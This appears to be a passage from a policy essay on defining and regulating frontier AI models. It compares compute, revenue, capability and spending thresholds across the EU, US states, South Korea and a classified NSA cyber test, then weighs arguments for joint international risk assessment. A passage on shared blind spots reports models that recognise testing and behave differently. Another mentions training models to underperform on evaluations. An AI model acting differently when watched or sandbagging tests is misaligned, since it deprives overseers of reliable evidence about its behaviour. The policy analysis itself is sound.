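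The European Commission can also add a model to the category by designation if it has not crossed the compute line, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It has to consider a list of criteria, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, which starts with the number of parameters, the data, the compute or its estimated cost, and the kinds of input and output. The Commission also mentions tests of capability, the number of users and access to tools. Its research centre published *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an outside study of one such criterion.

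Designation makes the EU's test harder to evade, because a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, can still be covered. It also makes the test less predictable, because a developer can calculate its compute but can't know how the Commission will weigh a million users against a mediocre benchmark score. The law makes this a little easier for developers, since the duties start only when the Commission informs them and they can ask for a reassessment after six months.

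These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026, and developers of models already on the EU market before the rules applied have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Llama 3.1 is old enough to qualify for the later deadline. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

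### 10^26 and the company's revenue

The higher threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Bas notes that the order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The lower threshold was meant to catch narrow but dangerous models that a single threshold would miss. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

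State law still uses the number. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in a note on later federal policy, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The Illinois legislature had only just passed its bill, SB 315, when the note appeared in June 2026.

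California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes by the developer. Anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish a report when releasing the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

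When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The revised version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's.

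South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It imposes safety duties above a training-compute threshold, which the government has set by decree at 10^26 operations. Ministers can therefore change the threshold without a new law. Unlike California's law, the act has no revenue threshold.

A revenue threshold is easy to apply, since companies already keep accounts, and it spares small firms the most expensive duties. Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a large company from avoiding those duties by moving its research into a subsidiary with no sales. But a company's revenue is only loosely connected to how dangerous its models are. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue yet could train the most capable model in the world without becoming a large frontier developer. Because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a fast-growing company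 can also stay below the threshold for months after its sales have passed it.

These American rules have no equivalent of the EU's designation. California's test is therefore more predictable than the EU's, but the law does not cover a developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, whatever its model can do.

### Why compute is becoming a worse guide

Larger training runs still tend to produce more capable models when developers use similar methods, but the methods keep changing.

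The oldest problem with compute thresholds is that algorithms improve. Bas cites estimates that the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling halves every 5 to 13 months. At the faster rate, a result that took 10^25 FLOP three years ago takes about 7 × 10^22 today, which is below even the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. The estimates date from 2023, but even at the slower rate, a fixed threshold soon excludes models as capable as those it originally covered.

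Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between training compute and capability. Practice on problems that a computer can mark, such as programming tasks, can make a model much better at those tasks with far less compute than pre-training uses. If Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B on a trillion tokens of its own practice attempts, generating them would have taken about two operations per parameter for each token and learning from them about six. The total would be roughly 3.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the compute used in pre-training. An addition that small could turn a model that can explain a software flaw into one that can exploit it. Some developers now use far more compute than this for reinforcement learning, which does raise the total, but the total still does not show what the model practised.

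Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, giving it much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer does not have to count the compute that went into the large model. This is defensible, because otherwise developers would have to count the compute of every model theirs learned from, and a start-up might have no way of knowing that figure. But it lets a developer report 10^24 FLOP for a model whose abilities come from a run of 10^26. By contrast, the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new one cost more than $5 million.

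Finally, a model's abilities now depend heavily on how much computing it does when someone uses it. Given more time, a reasoning model can try several approaches to a problem and check its own work. This computing happens after training, so it is not included in the training total. A developer can sell the same parameters in a quick version and a slow one that is much better at finding flaws in software, and a threshold based on training compute counts them as the same model.

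The legal test for modified models can miss the changes that people worry about. The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a new developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. For Llama 3.1, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore spend 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on modifying Llama without taking on a developer's duties, though it would have to notify the Commission if it spent the same amount on a model of its own. Few companies would do this. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm's commentary, raises a more realistic concern. It reports that the firm had seen institutions change what an open-weight model could do by using small data sets and far less than a third of the compute.

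Lawmakers could respond by updating the threshold, but it is not obvious whether they should raise or lower it. Bas suggests lowering it could make sense because better algorithms and cheaper chips make dangerous abilities available to more developers. Bas also gives a reason to raise it, since regulators with more experience can worry less about kinds of model they already understand. In Bas's list of the largest models of 2023, only GPT-4 was above 10^25, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. A regulator who defines frontier models by capability and wants to keep watching only a few leaders should raise the threshold as training runs grow, while one who defines them by danger and wants to catch every model at or above a fixed level of danger should lower it.

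The EU is better prepared than California to update its definition. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary and to add benchmarks, without a new Act. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions each year from 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

Despite these problems, compute is the only one of these measures that governments can apply before a model exists. If they used it only to decide which models to examine more closely, most of these errors would be tolerable. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would have to do some extra paperwork and testing. It is a more serious mistake to treat a model below the threshold as safe.

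### The NSA's classified test

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It created the category of "covered frontier model", based on what a model can do rather than the resources used to build it. The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects the most sensitive government networks, makes the decision after consulting other officials.

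A developer that wants to take part can first ask the government whether a model it is still developing would be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". It also works with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The order places the 30 days before the partners receive the model, although some news reports describe them as a period before public release.

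All of this is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. A legal analysis on Mondaq notes that the 30 days replaced a 90-day review the administration had considered. It suggests that participation may be close to compulsory in practice, since a company that refused would risk its reputation and national security scrutiny. Recent events support this. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that in June the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 effectively off the market until the company had strengthened their security.

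According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), a White House official said the government had completed the framework by its August deadline. Officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that the public and much of the industry did not know which models were covered, what the thresholds were or who the partners were.

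A lawsuit has since revealed a few details. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the rules' text, participants and legal basis (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold everything it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government's list of the withheld records includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and 28 messages to AI developers naming partners that the government had cleared to receive a covered model before release. The earliest message is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so the government was apparently treating at least one model as covered before it had finished writing the rules.

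This test is a better way to find dangerous models than a compute threshold. It should include a small distilled model that is good at hacking and exclude a huge one that is bad at it. It will also stay useful for longer, because it measures the ability itself, however the developer achieved it. The NSA will still have to revise the test as networks become harder to attack, or every new model will eventually pass it.

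It does much worse on predictability, because a developer cannot calculate whether its model is covered and has to ask. Latham & Watkins advised companies to approach the government early, since the threshold may never become public. The firm also guessed that the category would be no broader than the state laws, because the administration wanted light regulation. But a test of hacking ability and a count of operations measure different things, so the NSA's list could be shorter than California's and still include models that California's omits.

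Testing also costs more than counting. People with both technical skill and a security clearance have to build the tests, maintain them and run them on each candidate model. The government bears most of the cost. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking will have.

Keeping the test questions secret helps stop developers from evading the rules by training a model to do badly on the test. Bas gives this risk as a reason not to base a law on public benchmarks. But since the scheme is voluntary, a developer can avoid the test by not taking part. The Congressional Research Service lists this first among the possible gaps, along with criteria that are too narrow and a review too short to find the risks. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but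 was poor at hacking would not be covered.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, thinks the administration has taken secrecy too far. He told The Daily Signal for *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to "hide how the program works". This seems right, because publishing the questions would spoil the test, but publishing the procedure, the time limits and the grounds for appeal would not. The government says that releasing the records could cause grave damage to national security, and that the messages about partners draw on confidential customer lists. The customer lists are a reason to remove names, but they don't seem to justify withholding all seven pages of the framework, for which the government relies on other exemptions.

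The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a different objection, that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It recommends giving the assessment to federally funded research centres that already do classified work and take no money from AI developers, with the agencies keeping the final decision. That would keep the test secret and add a second opinion, but it would make the process longer. Several senators want to go further. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), they asked the administration to work with Congress on a public framework set out in law.

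### Regulating the company instead

All the tests so far attach duties to a model, or to a company because of a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that the law instead cover a developer based on a feature of its whole business, such as its spending on AI research and development. They gave around $1 billion a year as an illustration.

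Part of the argument is that compute thresholds are becoming less useful, for the reasons above. Another part is that many of the risks are not specific to any single model. Whether thieves can steal a model's weights depends on the developer's security. A developer may also use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and a law that applies on release would miss this period. It makes more sense to ask a developer how it handles security and internal use in general than to ask again for each model. Financial regulators similarly supervise banks as well as the products they sell.

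A spending test would be predictable, cost little to apply, and not cover start-ups and universities. It should also remain useful for a fairly long time, because a company at the frontier is likely to spend heavily even if training methods change. It is a better measure than California's revenue threshold for laboratories that have rich investors but no product.

A rule that covers only rich companies would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model, perhaps by using a cheaper method or fine-tuning an open-weight model that someone else paid to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that their approach has to replace every other kind of rule, and a lawmaker could keep a capability test for such cases. But the lawmaker would then have to define a dangerous model, which the proposal was meant to avoid. How serious this gap is depends on how long the companies that spend the most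 stay ahead. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind, so companies outside the rule could match each advance within months.

The rule could also be too broad. A carmaker may spend a billion dollars a year on self-driving software, which is narrow AI. To exclude such spending, the law would have to count only spending on general-purpose models, and someone would have to decide which models qualify and which salaries and chips to include. Companies have some freedom in how they classify research spending, and foreign companies may not publish the figures. This matters because the best open-weight models come from China.

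Evaluators can use the spending test to identify which companies to approach, but they still have to choose which models to test, because a company that meets the threshold may have dozens in development and on sale. The spending test works better as a basis for rules on security and internal procedures than as a definition of frontier AI.

### The same models under different tests

The table applies the tests to Llama 3.1 and three invented models. For the EU, it shows only the compute presumption, since the Commission could designate other general-purpose models. The last column uses the illustrative $1 billion figure from Ball and Ramakrishnan.

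| Model | EU: over 10^25 | California: over 10^26 | California: large developer's duties | US: covered frontier model | Company spends over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Not because of this model | Depends on a secret threshold | Yes |
| Start-up's model, 2 × 10^26, revenue $50 million, strong hacker | Yes | Yes | No | Probably, if the start-up takes part | No |
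| Small firm's distilled model, 5 × 10^24, strong hacker | No | No | No | Probably, if the firm takes part | No |
| Large company's model, 2 × 10^26, revenue $2 billion, weak hacker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

No two columns are the same. Part of the disagreement comes from different compute thresholds, and governments could remove it by agreeing on one. The rest comes from what they choose to measure. The California column counts one of the distilled model and the large company's model, and the federal column counts the other. Changing the compute threshold would not fix that without also bringing in a great many harmless models.

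This makes it risky to compare results by category across jurisdictions. If the EU reported that a tenth of its systemic-risk models had failed some safety test, and California reported the same for its frontier models, the two figures would describe different groups. California's would leave out models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, such as Llama 3.1. Nor would the lack of a published report in California show that anyone had found a model safe, since the model may have fallen below the compute threshold.

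EU and US rules differ on what counts as a single model. The Commission treats a model as the same one through all of its developer's later training, while the NSA's test applies to the model as submitted. If the developer then runs another round of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the EU still counts it as the same model, but the NSA's result describes only the version from before that training.

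Access to the results also differs. California requires developers to publish reports, the EU's documentation goes mainly to the Commission, and the American benchmark is classified. Other American results may become scarcer. In the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the senator asks about reports that the government had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If the reports are right, a British or Japanese evaluator who finds that a model is good at hacking may have no American result to compare with, and no way to check whether the NSA counts the model as covered.

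Countries that want to compare results can avoid much of this problem without harmonising their laws. They can agree which versions of which models to test, and record with each result which tools the model had, how long it could work on a problem and whether its safeguards were on. Evaluators would then choose what to test independently of the legal categories that determine who has to cooperate.

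## The arguments for assessing the risks jointly

At Bletchley Park in 2023, governments declared that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and are therefore best addressed through international cooperation. The text that the UK government published does not explain why the conclusion follows. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) gives a little more reasoning. It states that frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact, so the risks are global, and no state, company or international organisation can manage all of them alone.

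Both statements are plausible, but they don't establish that countries should assess the risks together. If one competent government tested every important model and published the results, the others could read them. The case for joint assessment therefore depends on reasons to think this won't happen or wouldn't be enough. There are at least five such reasons. They rest on different premises, so some may hold even if others fail.

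### Understanding, testing and rules

Governments can share an understanding of the risks, for example through a joint report by experts from many countries. They can also share testing by pooling methods, staff or access to models. Sharing rules is a much bigger step, because developers in every participating country would have the same duties, such as testing any model above a common capability threshold before release.

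At Bletchley, countries agreed mainly to build a shared understanding of the risks. A UK government press release before the summit, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, had said that such an understanding "can then inform how nations manage them". The declaration's agenda follows the same order, beginning with a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks and then turning to "respective risk-based policies", which may differ with each country's circumstances and laws. The declaration includes evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing in the part about national policies, so it apparently treats testing as something each country would largely develop for itself. A smaller group of states, without China, took up testing with the companies in a separate statement, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

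The Paris signatories went further on testing. They promised a common evaluation framework, a standard format for publishing non-sensitive findings, and a public repository for them. But they still left it to national authorities to set or recognise the safety standards that developers must meet.

### A test that costs one country and protects the rest

A company that emits carbon bears only a small part of the damage, so it has too little reason to stop. The UK Government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* uses this comparison to suggest that AI developers and countries face a similar problem. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes the same argument about states. A model built in one country might help someone design a toxic chemical or a cyberweapon for use in another, but the developer's home country usually decides whether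 anyone tests the model first.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a company is about to release a model whose expected worldwide harm is 100. A thorough test costs 4 and finds problems that the company then fixes, which cuts the expected harm to 90. A fifth of the harm would fall on the host country.

Benefit to the host: 1/5 × 10 = 2, which is less than the cost of 4

Benefit to all countries: 10, which is more than the cost of 4

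A host that considers only its own interests won't run the test, even though the world would be 6 better off if it did. The other countries gain 8 from the test, so they could pay the host 3 and still be 5 better off. The host would then pay 1 for a benefit of 2. This argument supports sharing the cost but doesn't require foreign evaluators to be present, though countries that pay for a test will probably want to check that the host carries it out properly.

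The argument fails if the host bears enough of the harm itself. With these numbers, the host will test without help once its share exceeds 40 percent. It may also have other reasons to test. If knowing what the model can do is worth 3 to its intelligence agencies, its total benefit is 5, and it will test. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "privileged group" for states that gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. The United States seems to be in this position on hacking, since the NSA has built its own test. Other countries benefit when a company fixes something the NSA finds. But a state that tests for its own reasons looks for the dangers it worries about most, and the NSA's test doesn't cover help with making pathogens.

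A test also reduces harm only if someone acts on the result. Suppose the repairs delay the release and cost the host another 5 in lost revenue. The total cost is now 9, which is still less than the worldwide benefit of 10, but the other countries would have to pay the host more than 7 of the 8 they gain. The cost of negotiating could easily use up the rest. It is therefore much easier for countries to agree to run a test than to agree on what to do about a bad result.

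All of this assumes that testing works. If the test cut the expected harm by only 3 percent, it would not be worth its cost even to the world as a whole.

### Results that others can use

Many governments can use the same model test result without using it up, which makes it what economists call a non-rival good. If ten countries each pay 4 units for the same test, they spend 40 in total. If one country runs the test and all ten spend 1 each on checking and interpreting it, they spend 14. Duplication also wastes experts' time, because a pathogen expert who repeats a colleague's test on one model could be examining another.

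A pure public good is also one that nobody can be kept from using. Blomquist and colleagues call a good that is non-rival but easy to withhold a "club good", and give satellite networks as an example. Test results are a public good if they are published and a club good if they are classified, as with the NSA's, which few people can see. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund evaluation infrastructure as a public good, much as they fund measurement standards, and should protect it by law from the companies whose models it measures. Public money would pay for the tests, but the savings from sharing also depend on governments' willingness to publish the results.

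Joint assessments also depend on comparable methods. If a model has a 10 percent chance of breaking into a test network on each independent attempt, an institute that allows one attempt has a 10 percent chance of seeing it succeed, while an institute that allows 20 has about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of seeing at least one success. The first may report that the model is weak at hacking and the second that it is dangerous, even though neither made a mistake.

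The World Internet Conference says that evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model depending on the risk categories, benchmarks and simulated attacks they use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends that evaluators record the conditions of each test, what counted as success, and how they drew conclusions about risk from the model's behaviour.

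Countries can make their test results comparable by agreeing on methods and then testing alone. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which parties pursue common goals separately and in parallel, from collaboration, in which they work together. Comparable testing requires only coordination. The bigger savings come later, if countries trust each other's results enough to skip their own tests. The World Internet Conference recommends this order, starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations and gradually exploring mutual recognition of results.

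### Racing rivals

Competition can lead governments to scrutinise models less than they would like. The UK discussion paper described a possible "race to the bottom" among developers, in which no company dares to adopt strict standards alone. Ho and colleagues have the same worry about states, since opponents of AI regulation already appeal to national competitiveness.

Whether joint assessment can help depends on the kind of race. Suppose two rival countries can each be strict or loose with their own developers. If both are strict, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one is loose, it gets ahead and receives 4, while the strict country gets 1. If both are loose, neither gets ahead, and each receives 2. Now suppose that loose scrutiny in either country also creates a risk that lowers both countries' payoffs by 2, and that the risk is no greater if both are loose.

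| The rival is | Payoff for being strict | Payoff for being loose | Strict, with the danger | Loose, with the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Loose | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Without the danger, being loose pays more whatever the rival does, so both countries are loose and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Knowing more about the rival doesn't help, because each country would gain by being loose even if it were certain that the other was strict. Only an enforceable agreement would change that.

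Given the danger, a country does best by being as strict or as loose as its rival. Information therefore matters a great deal. Joint assessment could show each government that the danger is real and give it some idea of how carefully the other is testing.

It is not clear which version is closer to the truth. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, which would make the race more like the second version. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion about companies. In its model, each lab counts only its own share of a hazard that everyone faces, but keeps all the benefit of moving faster, including better odds of winning the commercial prize. A September 2026 accord on safety controls would not slow the race in this model, because it leaves labs free to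 decide how much they devote to research. The accord's audits could reduce risk only by making labs put more effort into safety. Joint testing by governments would probably have the same limit, since it can make models safer without slowing anyone down.

The race argument also depends on the assumption that scrutiny would make a country lose its lead. A 30-day review, the longest the American scheme allows, would take up about a third of the lead that the best closed models had over the best open-weight model in December 2026. The delay is much shorter if evaluators can work while the developer is still preparing the release. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, the papers that discuss races mostly agree that competition undermines precautions. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can make cooperation credible and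 enforceable.

### Countries that cannot test alone

Most countries depend on foreign models, and Ho and colleagues point out that national regulation may fail even within a country's own borders because people there can use products from abroad.

Many governments also lack the means to test frontier models. The World Internet Conference assessed how well 24 countries were prepared for frontier AI risks, using public information up to August 2026. Most were relatively strong on institutions and weaker on technical safety and evaluation. Fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The Conference warns against extending these findings to other countries. But the world as a whole is unlikely to be better prepared, because 13 of the 24 countries were high-income and only three were lower-middle- or low-income.

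A government that cannot test AI models itself has to trust the developer or the developer's government, and they may not have checked for the risks that matter to that country. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found models produce more harmful content in languages with little training data. An American agency has little reason to check whether a chatbot will help with fraud in Kiswahili, but Kenyan researchers do, and in a 2025 joint exercise they wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation.

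Both countries can benefit. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Kiswahili, anyone with translation software can use the answer. The host country therefore has a reason of its own, beyond generosity, to involve Kenyan evaluators.

### Findings with many authors

If the NSA announced that a Chinese model was dangerous, people in Beijing might suspect it of trying to protect American companies. People in Washington would be just as suspicious of a Chinese warning about an American model. A finding signed by experts from both countries would be harder to dismiss, if readers believed the experts were free to disagree with their governments.

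Ho and colleagues propose an international commission on frontier AI, partly modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). For a recent IPCC assessment, 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers. Government representatives and scientists go through the panel's key documents line by line, which gives governments a stake in the result, but any change has to be consistent with the underlying scientific report.

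Assessing risks jointly would be much harder for AI than for climate science. When Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023, there was little research on advanced AI risks, and experts disagreed about some of the most basic questions, including whether AI could cause human extinction. A young discipline is also less able to withstand political pressure than an established one. A report with many authors can also be vague, because it is easiest to leave out whatever they disagree about. Such a report is most valuable when it also records those disagreements.

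This argument mainly supports shared understanding. It also supports shared testing to some extent, because a joint finding is more convincing if the signatories saw the evidence themselves. But a government can accept the finding and still choose its own policy.

### Secrets and dangerous knowledge

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways that cooperation between rivals could make the danger worse. Safety research can make AI more capable everywhere. It can also help a rival catch up, or reveal secrets about something other than AI, as when a test of attacks on power stations requires details of how the stations work. A partner could also use its access to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

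Evaluations raise several of these problems. Evaluators have to draw out a model's best performance, and their methods may also be useful to its owner. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" markedly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for. Joint exercises also risk giving partners access to the testing systems, and perhaps to the models.

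Bucknall and colleagues therefore judge that rivals would find it harder to share evaluations and infrastructure than to write common protocols or do research on verification. Common protocols mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much compute went into a training run. They still suggest that rivals try joint evaluations, starting with less sensitive subjects such as a model's tendency to give false or biased answers.

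The United States set a precedent for sharing sensitive safety technology in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both sides gained if neither had an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

The results of AI evaluations rarely divide neatly into those that are safe to share and those that are not. The strongest reasons for joint testing concern hacking and pathogens, where sharing is also most dangerous. Governments could share only their conclusions about what a model can do and keep the method secret. That works fairly well for a closed model, since the developer can fix it before anyone announces the finding. With an open-weight model, attackers would learn from the announcement which model to download, and nobody can recall the copies already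 released. The Paris signatories limited their promise to non-sensitive findings, which avoids this problem but may leave out the results that other countries need most.

### Everyone making the same mistake

If every country uses the same test, they will all miss the same dangers. If a test misses a certain danger 30 percent of the time, two such tests that fail independently will both miss it 9 percent of the time, and three will all miss it 2.7 percent of the time. But if the fault is in the test's design, the chance of missing the danger is still 30 percent after ten countries have run the same test.

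One such fault is already visible, because some models can tell when someone is testing them and behave differently as a result. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, the evaluation company Apollo Research found so much of this awareness in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of how the model would really behave. If a common test has a recognisable style, models may pass it in every country at once, even without being trained on it.

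*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes searching for known kinds of failure, which automated tools do well, from thinking of new kinds of harm, which benefits from people outside the group that built the model. Evaluators tend to combine the two jobs. The paper recommends that every benchmark include a list of the languages, jurisdictions and uses it leaves out. It also argues that outsiders need standing mandates and budgets, and cites a 1993 American guideline that made including women in drug trials a regular expectation.

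Joint assessment can either reduce blind spots or spread them, depending on whether countries pool different ideas or copy one test. Three independent tests at 4 each would cost 12, far less than the 40 for ten duplicates, and would catch much more than a single test. Truly independent teams would be hard to find, since evaluators read the same papers and often use the same software, but countries could get some of the benefit by designing their tests separately and reporting the results in a common way.

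### Slow consensus

International bodies tend to set standards slowly, and frontier AI changes fast. A record-setting model stays near the top of Epoch AI's index for only about four months, so a committee that needs a year to agree on a finding about it will publish when several better models are available. Ho and colleagues concede that this could keep their proposed commission from succeeding, and suggest that less formal expert panels may have to take on some of its work.

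This is a serious problem for shared rules but less serious for the other two. Scientists can agree quickly if governments do not have to approve every line. The *Singapore Consensus* followed a meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026 and is dated July. It revises an earlier edition and sets research priorities, which commit nobody to anything. Evaluators need even less agreement, because two institutes can test a model together in a few weeks and publish separate interpretations if they disagree.

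Ho and colleagues suggest that small groups of frontier or like-minded states deal with urgent risks, while a broader membership builds agreement over the longer term. One drawback is that countries which had no say at the beginning may be harder to recruit later.

### Free riders and spies

A country that would gain 1 from the test in the earlier example could refuse to pay and still benefit. Its refusal would not reduce what the others get, since they would still gain 9 from a test that costs 4. Free-riding does real damage when so many countries wait for someone else to pay that nobody does.

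Governments could exclude countries that do not contribute, for example by giving only contributors the detailed results. Ho and colleagues suggest that states might restrict imports of AI from countries without a certificate, as they keep out flights from places that lack international certification. Such pressure works best on rich countries that can afford to contribute. If used on the poorest, it would deny results to the governments least able to produce their own.

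Spying is harder to tolerate, because inspectors who visit a data centre to check one claim may also learn about its chips and security. Bucknall and colleagues use the Open Skies Treaty to show that rivals can limit what an inspection reveals. The treaty let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, and members agreed in advance which sensors the aircraft could carry and how much detail they could record. For AI, foreign evaluators might send their questions into a secure environment and receive only the scores. This would protect the model's weights, but the evaluators could not easily investigate a surprising score.

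Working only with allies avoids much of the risk of sharing secrets, and it is reasonable if the aim is to save money or compare methods. But it does little to address a race between the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Declaration, or to build trust between them. One bloc's findings about the other's models will persuade few people on the other side.

### Who controls a joint test

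Critics fear that large states will run joint assessment for their own purposes. Adan and colleagues studied the three joint exercises published by an international network of government AI testing institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In each exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's role grew from checking Kiswahili answers to writing its own tasks, but there is no record that it ever ran a model. The lead institutes ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with their own tools. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

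The records are more consistent with dominance by capable institutes than by large states. Singapore, a city-state, helped lead all three exercises, while Canada, a rich country, had no documented part in running models, and neither did Kenya. Adan and colleagues caution that the documents do not establish whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles or had no alternative.

Adan and colleagues worry more about who controls the exercise than about who attends it. A country that contributes questions but depends on others to run and score them cannot repeat the test when a new model appears, or check a result it doubts. Extra resources on the same terms would not change that. They recommend that each participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the exercise and be free to publish. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the need for secrecy, because information can leak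 from each additional institute with direct access. A workable compromise might be to give every participant full control over tests of fraud or of harmful answers in its own language, and to restrict the tests on pathogens.

Blomquist and colleagues raise a different concern about power. If safety becomes everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that can actually make models safer may find it easier to avoid blame. Joint assessment should therefore make clear who has to fix the problems evaluators find.

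### Why shared rules need a stronger case

Most of the reasons for sharing knowledge and tests do not apply to sharing rules. Two governments can agree that a model gives hackers real help and still respond differently, because one has better-defended hospitals or citizens more willing to accept risk. Different rules also let lawmakers compare results. If the EU's lower compute threshold covers dangerous models that California's does not, lawmakers elsewhere can learn from that, which they could not do under a single worldwide threshold.

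*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that coordination "does not require identical regulation everywhere" but does require attention to the gaps between countries. There is some historical support for starting with national or regional rules. Blomquist and colleagues describe how nuclear, aviation and food safety developed this way before international standards followed. After the Three Mile Island accident, for instance, American regulators tightened their own rules first.

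The race argument is an exception, because shared knowledge will not stop the race if each country would gain by regulating loosely even when it knows that its rival regulates strictly. Only common limits with some means of enforcement could stop it. Ho and colleagues think international monitoring might eventually be necessary in that case, but they note that negotiations over verification are difficult and often fail.

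Open-weight models are another exception. If nine countries out of ten prohibit the release of a model that could help someone start a pandemic, and the tenth allows it, people in all ten can download the model, so the nine bans make almost no difference. A shared rule would have to cover every country able to build such a model, and would therefore achieve little without China, where developers make the best open-weight models.

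## What governments have agreed to do together

Since 2023, governments have made their joint promises about frontier AI in political declarations rather than treaties. A treaty creates legal obligations for the states that join it, usually once they have ratified it. None of the declarations provides for ratification or penalties, so a government or company that breaks its promises risks little more than criticism. The binding rules on frontier models are still those that the EU and individual countries and states have made for themselves.

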